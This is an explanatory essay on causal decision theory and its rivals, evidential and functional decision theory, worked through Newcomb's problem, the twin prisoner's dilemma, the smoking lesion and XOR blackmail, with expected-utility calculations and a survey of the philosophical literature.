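# Causal decision theory, Newcomblike dependence and fair decision problems

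## Newcomb's problem, the prisoner's dilemma and three kinds of decision theory

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that a rational agent facing uncertainty should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. Philosophers developed it in the 1970s and early 1980s, largely in response to Newcomb's problem, in which a person's choice correlates with something the choice does not cause. Causal decision theorists ignore that correlation when choosing. Rival theorists take it into account, and the two sides still disagree about which approach is rational.

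Both sides start from expected utility. An outcome's utility measures how much the agent values it, and an act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Suppose that passing adds 100 to his utility, that the effort of studying lowers his utility by 10, and that he has a 90 percent chance of passing if he studies and a 50 percent chance if he does not. Studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 and not studying has one of 50, so he should study.

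One option dominates another when it does better in every possible state of the world. Dominance is a safe guide only when the states do not depend on the act. The student in the example is tempted by a different argument, which philosophers call a dominance argument. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he should not bother. The argument fails because whether he passes depends on whether he studies. In other cases people disagree about what "depend" means, and so about whether dominance is a safe guide.

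### Newcomb's problem

William Newcomb, a physicist in California, devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick heard it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), Nozick called the party "the most consequential party I have attended". Nozick published the problem in 1969. The version here, with its 99 percent predictor, comes from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017).

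An agent stands in front of two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99 percent of the time has already guessed which she will do. The opaque box contains the million if the predictor expected her to take only that box, and it is empty if the predictor expected her to take both. The agent knows all of this, and she knows that the predictor has now left and that nothing she does can change what is in the box.

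| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for two-boxing is a dominance argument, and this time the agent really cannot affect the state. Whether or not the million is there, two-boxing (the bottom row) pays $1,000 more than one-boxing (the top row).

The argument for one-boxing is that it has the higher expected payoff. If dollars measure utility and the predictor is 99 percent reliable about both choices, an agent who takes one box has a 99 percent chance of finding the million, for an average of $990,000. An agent who takes both has a 1 percent chance of the million plus a guaranteed thousand, for an average of $11,000.

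Newcomb's problem interested Nozick because it brings two respectable principles, dominance and maximizing expected utility, into conflict. He found that people split almost evenly over what to choose.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the psychological twin

The second problem comes from game theory. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had colleagues play a game of this form in 1950, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story about prisoners, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). In the story, a prosecutor separately offers each of two accomplices a better deal for confessing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both kept silent. Keeping silent is "cooperating" with one's accomplice and confessing is "defecting". Arbital's *Prisoner's Dilemma* has a convenient set of payoffs, with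 the first player's listed first:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| You defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. These payoffs include everything the players care about, so neither has a further reason, such as friendship or honor, to cooperate. In the one-shot version they play only once, so neither can reward or punish the other later. Defecting then dominates, because it earns 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. If both players defect for this reason, they get 1 each, though they would have got 2 each if both had cooperated.

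Now suppose the other player is a psychological twin, who reasons in the same way from the same considerations. Both players know this, but they sit in separate rooms. If their choices are sure to match, they can only get 2 each or 1 each. The dominance argument still applies, since neither player's choice can affect the other's. Two players who accept it both defect and get 1 each.

Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that each prisoner faces a Newcomb problem, with the other prisoner in the predictor's place. In his version of the dilemma, which uses the sums of money from Newcomb's problem, each prisoner may take a thousand dollars, and each gets a million if and only if the other does not take his thousand. In both problems, the chooser can take a sure thousand, may also get a million, and cannot affect whether the million comes. The one apparent difference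 is that the million depends on a prediction in Newcomb's problem and on another person's choice in the dilemma.

Lewis removed that difference in steps:

1. A prediction need not come before the choice. Making it early is just one way to ensure that the choice does not affect it.
2. Nobody need actually predict anything. It is enough that the million depends on some process whose result could have supported a prediction.
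3. One such process is simulation: put a replica of the chooser in the same predicament and see what the replica does.
4. The most readily available replica is another person in the same predicament, such as the other prisoner.

An ordinary accomplice is a poor replica, but Lewis showed that even a poor replica can be reliable enough for one-boxing to have the higher expected value, calculated from the odds as above. This holds whenever the average reliability of the predictive process exceeds (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. With Newcomb's sums, the threshold is 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss.

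The threshold is much higher with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Defecting always gains a player 1, and the other player's cooperation is always worth 2 to her, so *r* is one half and the threshold is 0.75. She must be more than 75 percent confident that the other player's choice will match hers before cooperating has the higher expected payoff. Below the threshold, as Lewis accepted, defecting is rational on either way of reckoning. Some later philosophers doubt that every prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem, because the chooser may know different things about a partner than about a predictor.

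Lewis favored taking both boxes and defecting, however alike the partners are. His paper makes it hard to give different answers to the two problems, though it does not settle which answer is right. It also weakens the complaint that Newcomb's problem is too outlandish to matter, since prisoner's dilemmas are common in real life.

### Three questions about an act

A causal decision theorist asks which act would cause the best outcome. When she compares her options, she holds fixed everything that her act does not cause, including the contents of the opaque box and her twin's choice. She therefore takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and defects in the prisoner's dilemma.

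According to evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act that she would most welcome learning she had chosen. If she learned that she had one-boxed, she could be 99 percent confident of receiving the million. If she learned that she had cooperated, she could infer that her twin had probably cooperated too. On the standard form of EDT, she therefore takes one box and cooperates, without assuming that her act causes the million to be there or her twin to cooperate.

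Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of theories on which an agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever it is run or predicted. She picks the output that leads to the best outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma against her twin, she reasons that they are both reasoning in the same way. They will get 2 each if this reasoning leads to cooperation and 1 each if it leads to defection, so she cooperates. She takes one box in Newcomb's problem for the same reason, because the predictor has an accurate model of how she decides.

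| Theory | The agent's question | Newcomb's problem | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Which act causes the best outcome? | Both boxes, usually $1,000 | Defect, 1 each |
| EDT | Which act would be the best news? | One box, usually $1,000,000 | Cooperate, 2 each |
| LDT | Which output of my decision procedure leads to the best outcome? | One box, usually $1,000,000 | Cooperate, 2 each |

EDT and LDT agree in both problems for different reasons, but they disagree in other cases. Suppose a harmless habit is a symptom of a disease but does not cause it. Standard EDT recommends avoiding the habit because it is evidence of the disease. LDT does not, because the disease involves neither a copy nor a prediction of the agent's decision procedure.

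LDT is by far the youngest of the three. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had earlier proposed "superrationality", the idea that rational players in the same position should expect to reach the same conclusion and choose with that in mind. Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006) explored related ideas. Much of the later work began on LessWrong, an online forum, where Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) proposed choosing by the logical consequences of one's algorithm returning one output instead of another. This proposal became known as updateless decision theory. Within a week, Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) summarized his own version, and his longer report, *Timeless Decision Theory*, followed in 2010. Yudkowsky and Soares set out a later member of the family, functional decision theory (FDT), in 2017.

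A central part of logical decision theory is unfinished. To use the theory, an agent must work out what would be the case if a given computation had a different output, and Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* acknowledges that its supporters have no general algorithm for this. The answer seems obvious in the twin dilemma, but less so when the other player reasons only somewhat as the agent does.

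CDT has been the leading view among academic specialists, though the best evidence is indirect because it comes from surveys about Newcomb's problem, not about the theories themselves. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report a 2020 survey of philosophers in which 39.0 percent of those who answered the question accepted or leaned toward two boxes and 31.2 percent toward one, while the rest gave some other answer. Among the 48 decision theorists in the breakdown by specialty in *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 73 percent favored two boxes and 21 percent favored one. The group is small, and some who favor two boxes may not accept CDT, since some refined versions of EDT also lead to two-boxing. Still, the majority is large, and LDT's supporters are arguing against most specialists in the subject.

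### The twin and the lone defector

The twin dilemma seems to count strongly against CDT, since two CDT agents get 1 each where two LDT agents get 2 each, and the CDT agents can predict this. But a single CDT agent does better than the LDT agents around it if they cannot tell which player they are facing. If there are enough LDT agents, they do best by cooperating, because their choices vary together. The CDT agent defects and gets 3 against each opponent, while the LDT agents get 2 against one another and 0 against the CDT agent.

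Wei Dai raised a small version of this puzzle in 2009, in a comment on Yudkowsky's summary. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. Two AI programs run timeless decision theory, and you submit a third program to play with them. The first two programs know what kind of program you submitted, but not whether their opponent in a given game is yours or the other timeless program.

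If you submit a CDT program, each of the two timeless programs has an even chance of being paired with the other. If a timeless program cooperates, so does the other, and it gets 5 half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 2.5. If it defects, so does the other, and it gets 1 whichever program it meets. Both therefore cooperate, while your program defects and gets 6. If you had submitted a timeless program instead, all three would have cooperated and yours would have got 5.

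Yudkowsky's first reply was that the example might not be the kind of problem his theory was meant for, because the two kinds of program face different payoffs. The other players respond to how a program decides, not only to what it does. Causal decision theorists have a similar complaint about Newcomb's problem, where the million dollars is usually available to one-boxers but not to two-boxers. Each side has a game that its own agents win and a reason to discount the game they lose. We need to know which of these games is a fair test of both kinds of agent before either result can count for or against CDT.

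## How causal decision theory scores an act

To judge whether a game treats CDT fairly, we need to know how a CDT agent uses her knowledge that another player thinks as she does. She uses it to form her beliefs, including her forecast of what the other player will do, and sets it aside only when she compares her own acts.

CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend the act with the highest expected utility, which depends on how probable each outcome is if the agent performs the act. The theories disagree about the word "if". Arbital's *Causal decision theories* brings out two readings of it with a pair of sentences about the Kennedy assassination:

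- If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did.
- If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have.

"If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did" is true, since somebody certainly shot Kennedy. Anyone who thinks that Oswald acted alone will reject "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have." We assess the first sentence by imagining that we learn Oswald was innocent and adjusting the rest of our beliefs to fit. For the second, we keep history as it was up to Oswald's decision, change the decision, and work out what would have followed.

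EDT uses the first kind of supposition and CDT uses the second. Yudkowsky and Soares, who side with CDT on this point, describe an agent who may pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If she learned that she had picked up the $1, she might infer that she had a good reason, such as a nearby stranger buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she had simply taken the $1 instead of the $100, there would have been no such stranger and she would have been $99 poorer.

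### Dependency hypotheses

In Lewis's 1981 version of CDT, each state of the world fully specifies how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on her present acts. Lewis called such a state a dependency hypothesis. The agent may not know which dependency hypothesis is true, so she divides her credence (her degree of belief) among them. Nothing she does now can affect which one is true.

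The student has a 90 percent chance of passing his exam if he studies and a 50 percent chance if he does not. If we assume studying never causes anyone to fail, there are three dependency hypotheses. The credences below match these chances, and the last two columns give his utility, counting 100 for a pass and −10 for the effort of studying.

| Dependency hypothesis | Credence | If he studies | If he does not |
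|---|---|---|---|
| He would pass either way | 0.5 | 90 | 100 |
| He would pass only if he studied | 0.4 | 90 | 0 |
| He would fail either way | 0.1 | −10 | 0 |

Weighting each row by its credence gives 80 for studying and 50 for not studying, as before. The table also shows the flaw in the student's argument that studying is wasted effort whether he passes or fails. Studying is wasted effort in the top and bottom rows, but he left out the middle row, where it makes him 90 better off.

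In general, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Lewis's theory, the causal score of an act A is

U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A & K)

The sum runs over every dependency hypothesis K. P(K) is the agent's credence in K, and V(A & K) is how much she values performing A when K is true. EDT's score can use the same states. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, gives a general expansion that yields

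V(A) = Σ P(K | A) × V(A & K)

where P(K | A) is her credence in K on the supposition that she learns she has performed A. The formulas differ only in this weight. In EDT it can change from one act to the next, and in CDT it cannot. If performing an act would tell the agent nothing about which dependency hypothesis is true, P(K | A) equals P(K) and the theories agree. This is why they agree about most everyday decisions, and why it takes something like a predictor or a twin to separate them.

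The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes the same disagreement as one about what may count as a state. Both theories can then use a single formula with unconditional credences. EDT requires states to be probabilistically independent of the acts, while CDT requires them to be causally independent.

### The calculation for Newcomb's problem

Two dependency hypotheses are enough for Newcomb's problem: the opaque box is full whatever the agent does, or it is empty whatever she does. Let *p* be her credence that the box is full. CDT's scores, in dollars, are:

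- One-boxing: *p* × 1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = 1,000,000*p*
- Two-boxing: *p* × 1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × 1,000 = 1,000,000*p* + 1,000

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whatever *p* is, so the agent can reach CDT's recommendation without estimating *p* at all.

EDT uses a different value of *p* for each act. The agent's credence that the box is full is 0.99 given that she one-boxes and 0.01 given that she two-boxes, so EDT scores one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000.

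(Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first of these at one point. This is a slip, and they give $990,000 for the same sum later.)

EDT therefore favors one-boxing by $979,000. One-boxing costs the agent the sure $1,000, but it also raises her credence in the million by 98 percentage points, which is worth $980,000. CDT counts the $1,000 but leaves out the $980,000, because one-boxing would give her evidence of the million without causing it to be there.

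Although CDT uses one value of *p* for both acts, that value depends on what the agent expects herself to do. If *q* is her credence that she will one-box, then *p* = 0.99*q* + 0.01(1 − *q*). Three values of *q* give these scores:

| Her credence that she will one-box | *p* | CDT's score for one box | CDT's score for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 100% | 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| 50% | 0.50 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
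| Almost 0% | 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |

A CDT agent who follows the argument so far can foresee that she will take both boxes, so she should end up in the bottom row. There she expects $11,000 from two-boxing, which is what two-boxers average and also the figure EDT gives. The theories differ only on one-boxing, which CDT scores at $10,000 and EDT at $990,000.

(The credences in the table stop just short of certainty for EDT's sake. A probability conditional on an act that the agent is certain not to perform is undefined, so EDT cannot score such an act. CDT has no such difficulty.)

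### Other versions of the theory

The earliest version of CDT did without dependency hypotheses. Robert Stalnaker proposed it in a letter to Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed and published it in 1978. They weighted each outcome by the agent's credence in a counterfactual conditional:

U(A) = Σ P(if I did A, O would result) × V(O)

The sum here runs over outcomes O. In Newcomb's problem, the agent should give the same credence to "if I took only the opaque box, it would be full" and "if I took both boxes, the opaque one would be full", because her act doesn't affect the contents. That credence is *p*, and the scores are the same as on Lewis's formula.

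This version runs into trouble when nothing settles what would have happened. Suppose someone offers you a $1 bet on a coin toss and charges you $100 to enter it. You would lose either $99 or $100. But because the toss is a matter of chance, perhaps it is neither true that you would win if you bet nor true that you would lose if you bet. Both conditionals then get a credence of zero, so the bet scores zero despite the certain loss. Gallow uses this example to explain why later authors wanted a more general version. Lewis's dependency hypotheses may specify what the chances would be if the agent performed each act, without naming a definite outcome.

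Brian Skyrms wanted to avoid relying on unanalyzed counterfactuals, so his states describe the factors outside the agent's influence that causally affect the results of her acts. Howard Sobel and James Joyce generalized the theory in another direction. On their approach, the agent considers how things might go if she performed the act in each way the world might be, and redistributes her credence accordingly. This works even if the chances themselves are indeterminate.

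Gallow proves that the formulas of Lewis, Skyrms, Sobel and Joyce give the same scores under certain conditions. The main ones are that there is a fact about what the chances would be given each act, and that the agent has no evidence about the future that bypasses those chances. The 1978 formula agrees with the others under a stronger condition, that there is a fact about which outcome each act would be certain to produce. Armendt thought the versions he knew were very much alike in spirit, but that their differences were philosophically significant. Every version recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and defecting in the twin dilemma.

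### Setting an act on a causal graph

Many recent authors write CDT in the notation of Judea Pearl's mathematical theory of causal models. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. In Arbital's example, the season affects whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler both affect whether the sidewalk is wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery.

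If you notice that the sprinkler is on, you learn something about the season, and so about the chance of rain. If you turn it on yourself, you learn nothing about either, though you should now expect a wet sidewalk. Pearl's do operator represents turning it on yourself. To calculate the effect of do(sprinkler = on), you cut the arrow from the season to the sprinkler, set the sprinkler to "on", recompute everything downstream of it, and leave the rest unchanged.

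The mathematics is a small change to a product. Ordinarily, the probability of a complete assignment of values to the graph is

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π P(xᵢ | direct causes of xᵢ)

with one factor for each variable. When you set a variable with the do operator, you delete its factor, because its usual causes no longer determine its value, and you keep all the other factors. Assignments that give the variable any other value get a probability of zero.

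On this approach, a CDT agent picks the act *a* with the highest expected utility given do(act = *a*) and whatever she has observed. In Yudkowsky and Soares's graph for Newcomb's problem, the agent's predisposition affects both her act and the prediction. The prediction determines what is in the opaque box, and the contents and the act together determine her payoff. She scores one-boxing as follows:

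1. She sets the act to one-boxing and cuts the arrow that runs to it from her predisposition.
2. She leaves her predisposition, the prediction and the contents of the box as they were, so the probability that the box is full is still *p*.
3. She recomputes her payoff, the only thing downstream of the act, and gets an expected value of 1,000,000*p*.

The same steps for two-boxing give 1,000,000*p* + 1,000, so the graph and Lewis's formula agree.

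The twin dilemma works in the same way. The agent's choice does not cause the twin's, so the probability that the twin cooperates stays the same when she sets her own act. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and a credence *p* that the twin cooperates, cooperating scores 2*p* and defecting scores 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1. The blog post *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* objects to holding the twin's choice fixed while varying the agent's when the twin is a perfect copy, because the two choices must then be the same.

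*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes the data each theory would need. An EDT agent could record what similar people chose and received when they faced the problem. A CDT agent would need a randomized experiment in which an outsider assigned the choices in a way the predictor could not foresee. In the observational data, one-boxers would be far richer than two-boxers. In the experiment, both groups would find the million equally often, and the people told to take both boxes would be $1,000 richer on average. CDT bases its recommendation on the experiment, although an agent making up her own mind is in the same position as the people in the observational data.

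### Where functional decision theory intervenes

FDT keeps the do operator and applies it to a different node. Write P for the agent's beliefs, G for her graph and *x* for her observations, and write E for expected utility. The three theories then tell her to choose the *a* that maximizes:

- EDT: E(utility | act = *a*, observations = *x*)
- CDT: E(utility | do(act = *a*), observations = *x*)
- FDT: E(utility | do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*))

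Inside the last formula, FDT(P, G, *x*) is a variable in the agent's model of the world. It stands for the output of her decision procedure given these beliefs, this graph and these observations. Her model can include this variable before she knows the output.

In the FDT agent's graph for Newcomb's problem, this variable replaces the predisposition and has arrows to both her act and the prediction. When she sets it to one-boxing, her act and the prediction both change, and the box is 99 percent likely to be full. One-boxing therefore scores $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. EDT gives the same scores, but she reaches them by setting a variable rather than by treating her act as news.

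| Theory | Variable | What the agent does with it | What varies with it in Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Her act | Supposes that she has learned its value | Predisposition, prediction, contents, payoff |
| CDT | Her act | Sets its value | Payoff only |
| FDT | Output of her decision procedure | Sets its value | Act, prediction, contents, payoff |

FDT also treats observations differently. A CDT agent updates her beliefs on what she has seen and then sets her act. An FDT agent instead sets the output that her procedure gives on the input she has seen. This difference doesn't matter in the standard Newcomb's problem, where the agent sees nothing informative before choosing, but it does when both boxes are transparent.

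Intervening on a player's decision rule instead of her act gives twins reason to cooperate only if the intervention also changes the other twin's rule. MacDermott and colleagues consider two players whose decision rules come from the same source code. If changing a player's rule means physically altering the compiled program on her own machine, her twin's program stays the same and she still has reason to defect. If it means changing what the source code compiles to everywhere, her twin's rule changes too. FDT needs the second reading. It relies on what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence, a relation between systems that compute the same function.

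The FDT formula therefore needs a graph that shows how everything else varies with the output of a computation, and logical decision theory does not yet have a complete method for constructing one. CDT can rely on Pearl's account of how to work out causal structure from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that FDT's formula has shakier foundations than CDT's because it lacks a similar account.

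### What a causal decision theorist is blind to

A CDT agent believes in correlations between her acts and things outside her control, although some people call CDT blind to correlations. In *The causal decision theorist's guide to managing the news*, Gallow (2020) states the orthodox position that an act can give you information about things outside your control, but you should not use that information when deciding what to do.

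Suppose a CDT agent is 99 percent sure that her twin will choose as she does, and she has decided to defect. She is now about 99 percent sure that her twin is defecting too, so she realistically expects 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.02 from the game. To score cooperating, she keeps the same probabilities for her twin and gets 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.02. If she learned that she had somehow cooperated after all, she would expect 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. She can work out all three numbers, but as a causal decision theorist she compares only 1.02 and 0.02.

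A causal decision theorist may have any credence about her twin's choice, and she may revise it whenever she learns something, including something about her own intentions. She ignores the link between their choices only in that, at any given moment, she must use the same credence to score every act.

A variant of Newcomb's problem from Arbital shows that the revisions can matter. The agent must pay tax at 50 percent on whatever she takes, unless she pays a $900 fee that makes it all tax-free. She chooses whether to pay at the same time as she chooses her boxes. Suppose the predictor never errs. If she takes both boxes, her take-home pay is:

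| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Both boxes, no fee | $500,500 | $500 |
| Both boxes, fee paid | $1,000,100 | $100 |

Two thirds of the population take one box, and the agent starts with a credence of two thirds that the opaque box is full. On that basis, taking both boxes and paying the fee has the highest causal score, about $667,000. But she is about to take both boxes, so the box is empty and she will go home with $100. If she notices what she is about to do and revises her credence first, she will see that the fee is a waste and go home with $500. The correlation has told her not to pay the fee, and it has still given her no reason to leave a box behind. (In some other problems, each revision reverses her choice, and it is less clear where she should stop.)

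Causal decision theorists expect to do poorly in Newcomb's problem. Lewis wrote of himself and his fellow two-boxers in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, "We knew what to expect". In his account, one-boxers go by conditionals like "if I take one box I will be a millionaire", and two-boxers go by ones like "if I took only one box, I would be poorer by a thousand". A two-boxer can accept both conditionals but thinks only the second bears on what to do.

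Yudkowsky and Soares challenge the second kind of conditional with the example of a CDT agent named Carl, who faces a perfect predictor, takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. Asked what would have happened if he had taken one box, Carl says that he would have left with nothing. For that to happen, the predictor would have had to be wrong, and Carl knows it never is. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that Carl's beliefs about the facts are accurate, but that he breaks too many correlations when he imagines his alternatives. Lewis would have given the same answer as Carl, because the single box was already empty when Carl chose, and Lewis refused to count conditionals that "back-track" from a different choice to a different past.

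## Correlations with predictors, copies and common causes

Yudkowsky and Soares want Carl to preserve more correlations than he does when he imagines his alternatives, but not all of them. They agree with causal decision theorists that some of the things a choice is evidence for have no bearing on whether to make it. The disagreement is about which ones. A choice can go together with a fact that it does not cause in at least three ways:

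- Something earlier, such as a gene, influences both the choice and the fact.
- Someone predicts the choice and acts on the prediction.
- A copy of the agent faces the same problem and reasons through it in the same way.

### The smoking lesion

The standard example of a shared cause is the smoking lesion, which Brian Skyrms described in 1980. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99 percent of them a fatal lung cancer. One percent of people without the lesion get the cancer too, and smoking itself does no harm. The agent cannot tell whether she has the lesion. She values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000.

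For simplicity, suppose that everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. The numbers then match Newcomb's problem, with smoking in place of two-boxing and survival in place of the million. Under standard EDT, abstaining is worth $990,000 and smoking $11,000, so an EDT agent abstains. A CDT agent holds her chance of cancer fixed, so smoking is worth $1,000 more to her whatever that chance is.

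It seems right to ignore the correlation here. If half the population has the lesion, half will get cancer whatever theory they follow, so abstaining prevents no cancer. People average $501,000 each if they all smoke and $500,000 if they all abstain.

As an objection to EDT, though, the example is weak. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke and there would be no correlation. For the objection to work, the EDT agent must therefore live among people who decide differently from her, without knowing it. She must also be unsure of her own desires, because someone with the lesion would normally notice that she loves smoking, and once she knows that, smoking gives her no further evidence of the lesion. Ellery Eells developed this reply, known as the "tickle defense", which allows an EDT agent to smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares concede all this and recommend that philosophers abandon the problem.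 The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a journal and published his criticisms as *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), adds that medical cases of this kind would have to be highly unusual, as Arif Ahmed and Huw Price have argued.

### The blackmail letter

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, devised a problem that avoids these difficulties. It later became known as XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or", which requires exactly one of two things to be true. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, tell it about a homeowner who hears a rumor that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumor is true. The predictor also works out whether she would pay $1,000 on receiving a certain letter, and sends it only if exactly one of these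 is true:

- She has no termites and will pay.
- She has termites and will not pay.

The letter explains all this and asks for the money. There are four possible cases:

| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| She would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

Once she has the letter, paying would be proof that she has no termites and refusing would be proof that she has them. An EDT agent therefore compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000, and pays. CDT and FDT agents refuse, because paying does not get rid of termites. The table bears them out. Someone who would pay loses the million if she has termites, just as a refuser does, and loses $1,000 more than a refuser if she has none. (Levinstein and Soares charge the payer $1,000 in both columns, but if she has termites she gets no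 letter and has nothing to pay. The verdict is the same either way.)

Soares and Fallenstein's original version involves larger sums. An AI that trades stocks assigns a 0.4 percent chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the letter demands $100 million. An AI that would pay has an expected loss of 0.004 × 150 + 0.996 × 100 = $100.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for one that would refuse.

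An EDT agent can correctly reply that, among people who receive the letter, payers lose far less than refusers, but this is only because of how the predictor chooses whom to write to. Payers' houses are as likely to have termites as anyone else's. The tickle defense does not help EDT here, because the correlation does not come from the agent's desires, and she pays even if she knows herself perfectly.

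The problem also shows that an agent can have good reason to ignore a correlation even when a predictor is involved. A CDT agent holds both the termites and the letter fixed, while an FDT agent holds only the termites fixed and thinks that whether she receives the letter depends on what her decision procedure recommends.

### Subjunctive dependence and the two calculators

To explain subjunctive dependence, Yudkowsky and Soares describe two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. If one displays 7336, you can be fairly sure that the other does too. The displays match because both calculators are computing the same sum, though neither affects the other and their designs may differ. The calculators may have some historical causes in common, but the match doesn't require this, since humans and aliens who had discovered arithmetic independently could build calculators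 that agree.

On FDT, an agent and her copy are like the two calculators, and so are an agent and a predictor with an accurate model of how she reasons. If she imagines her reasoning coming out differently, she should imagine the copy's or the model's coming out differently too. An imperfect model weakens the link without removing it.

Some correlations involve no subjunctive dependence. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colors do not depend on each other, because buying a green one in Paris would have left the one in Tokyo pink. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, if someone writes down what a calculator displays, what she writes also depends on the sum.

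Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that EDT agents preserve too many correlations when they imagine their alternatives and that CDT agents preserve too few. The theories treat the correlated fact in each problem as follows:

| Problem | Correlated fact | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking lesion | Cancer | Fixed, so smoke | Varies, so abstain | Fixed, so smoke |
| XOR blackmail | Termites | Fixed, so refuse | Varies, so pay | Fixed, so refuse |
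| Newcomb's problem | Contents of the box | Fixed, so take both | Varies, so take one | Varies, so take one |
| Twin dilemma | Twin's choice | Fixed, so defect | Varies, so cooperate | Varies, so cooperate |

A causal decision theorist will say that EDT makes the same mistake in all four rows and that FDT repeats it in the last two. Gibbard and Harper argued that it is inconsistent to endorse both one-boxing and smoking. In both problems, something the agent's act cannot affect determines whether she gets the million, and she then chooses whether to take a sure thousand. FDT's supporters need to show that a predictor differs from a lesion in a way that matters to the choice.

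### The precommitment test

Yudkowsky argued in a 2010 report that they do differ. In his example, a CDT agent can accept or decline each of two binding commitments. The first makes her take only one box and takes effect before the predictor predicts her choice. The second stops her from smoking and takes effect before any cancer spreads. She accepts the first because it causes the predictor to expect one-boxing, which raises her expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000. She declines the second because it would cost her the $1,000 she gets from smoking without changing her chance of cancer.

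Even a CDT agent recognizes that her disposition to take one box or two affects the prediction in Newcomb's problem, while her disposition to smoke does not affect the lesion in the smoking lesion problem. It does not follow that she should take one box after the predictor has left. If you offered her a commitment to take one box at that point, she would turn it down, since it would cost her $1,000 and bring her nothing.

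Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit yourself to an act, it is also rational to behave as though you had. The philosopher Will MacAskill rejects that step in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He holds that a causal decision theorist can judge acts and dispositions separately. On his view, it may be best to be the sort of person who cooperates, because of how others will treat you, even though defecting is the right act. The test does not settle this disagreement.

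The test also classifies cases differently from FDT. Suppose an agent's twin, like the aliens' calculator, developed independently on a distant planet. A CDT agent would never commit herself to cooperate, however early she had the chance, because doing so would not affect the twin. Under FDT, the twin's choice still depends on her procedure. Timing matters under CDT even with ordinary copies. Soares and Fallenstein note that if you could reprogram one of two identical agents after the copying but before the game, then under CDT you should make it defect.

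### Predictors that use a mere correlate

A predictor need not model anyone's reasoning. MacAskill imagines one who predicts from nationality alone, knowing that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. Suppose 99 percent of each group follows its custom and equal numbers of each play. One-boxers then average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000, as in the usual problem. Yet an FDT agent takes both boxes, because her nationality does not depend on what her decision procedure recommends. Levinstein and Soares accept the same verdict when the predictor relies on eye color.

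MacAskill objects that most ways of predicting people are like this, so FDT would recommend two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, even though one-boxing was supposed to be one of FDT's attractions. Abram Demski, a defender of FDT who replied to MacAskill in detail, has some sympathy with the objection but doubts that one-boxing is right when the method of prediction is so weak. Two-boxing is easy enough to defend in these cases because, as *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) points out, a Scot who takes both boxes gets the best possible result, $1,001,000 with the usual payoffs.

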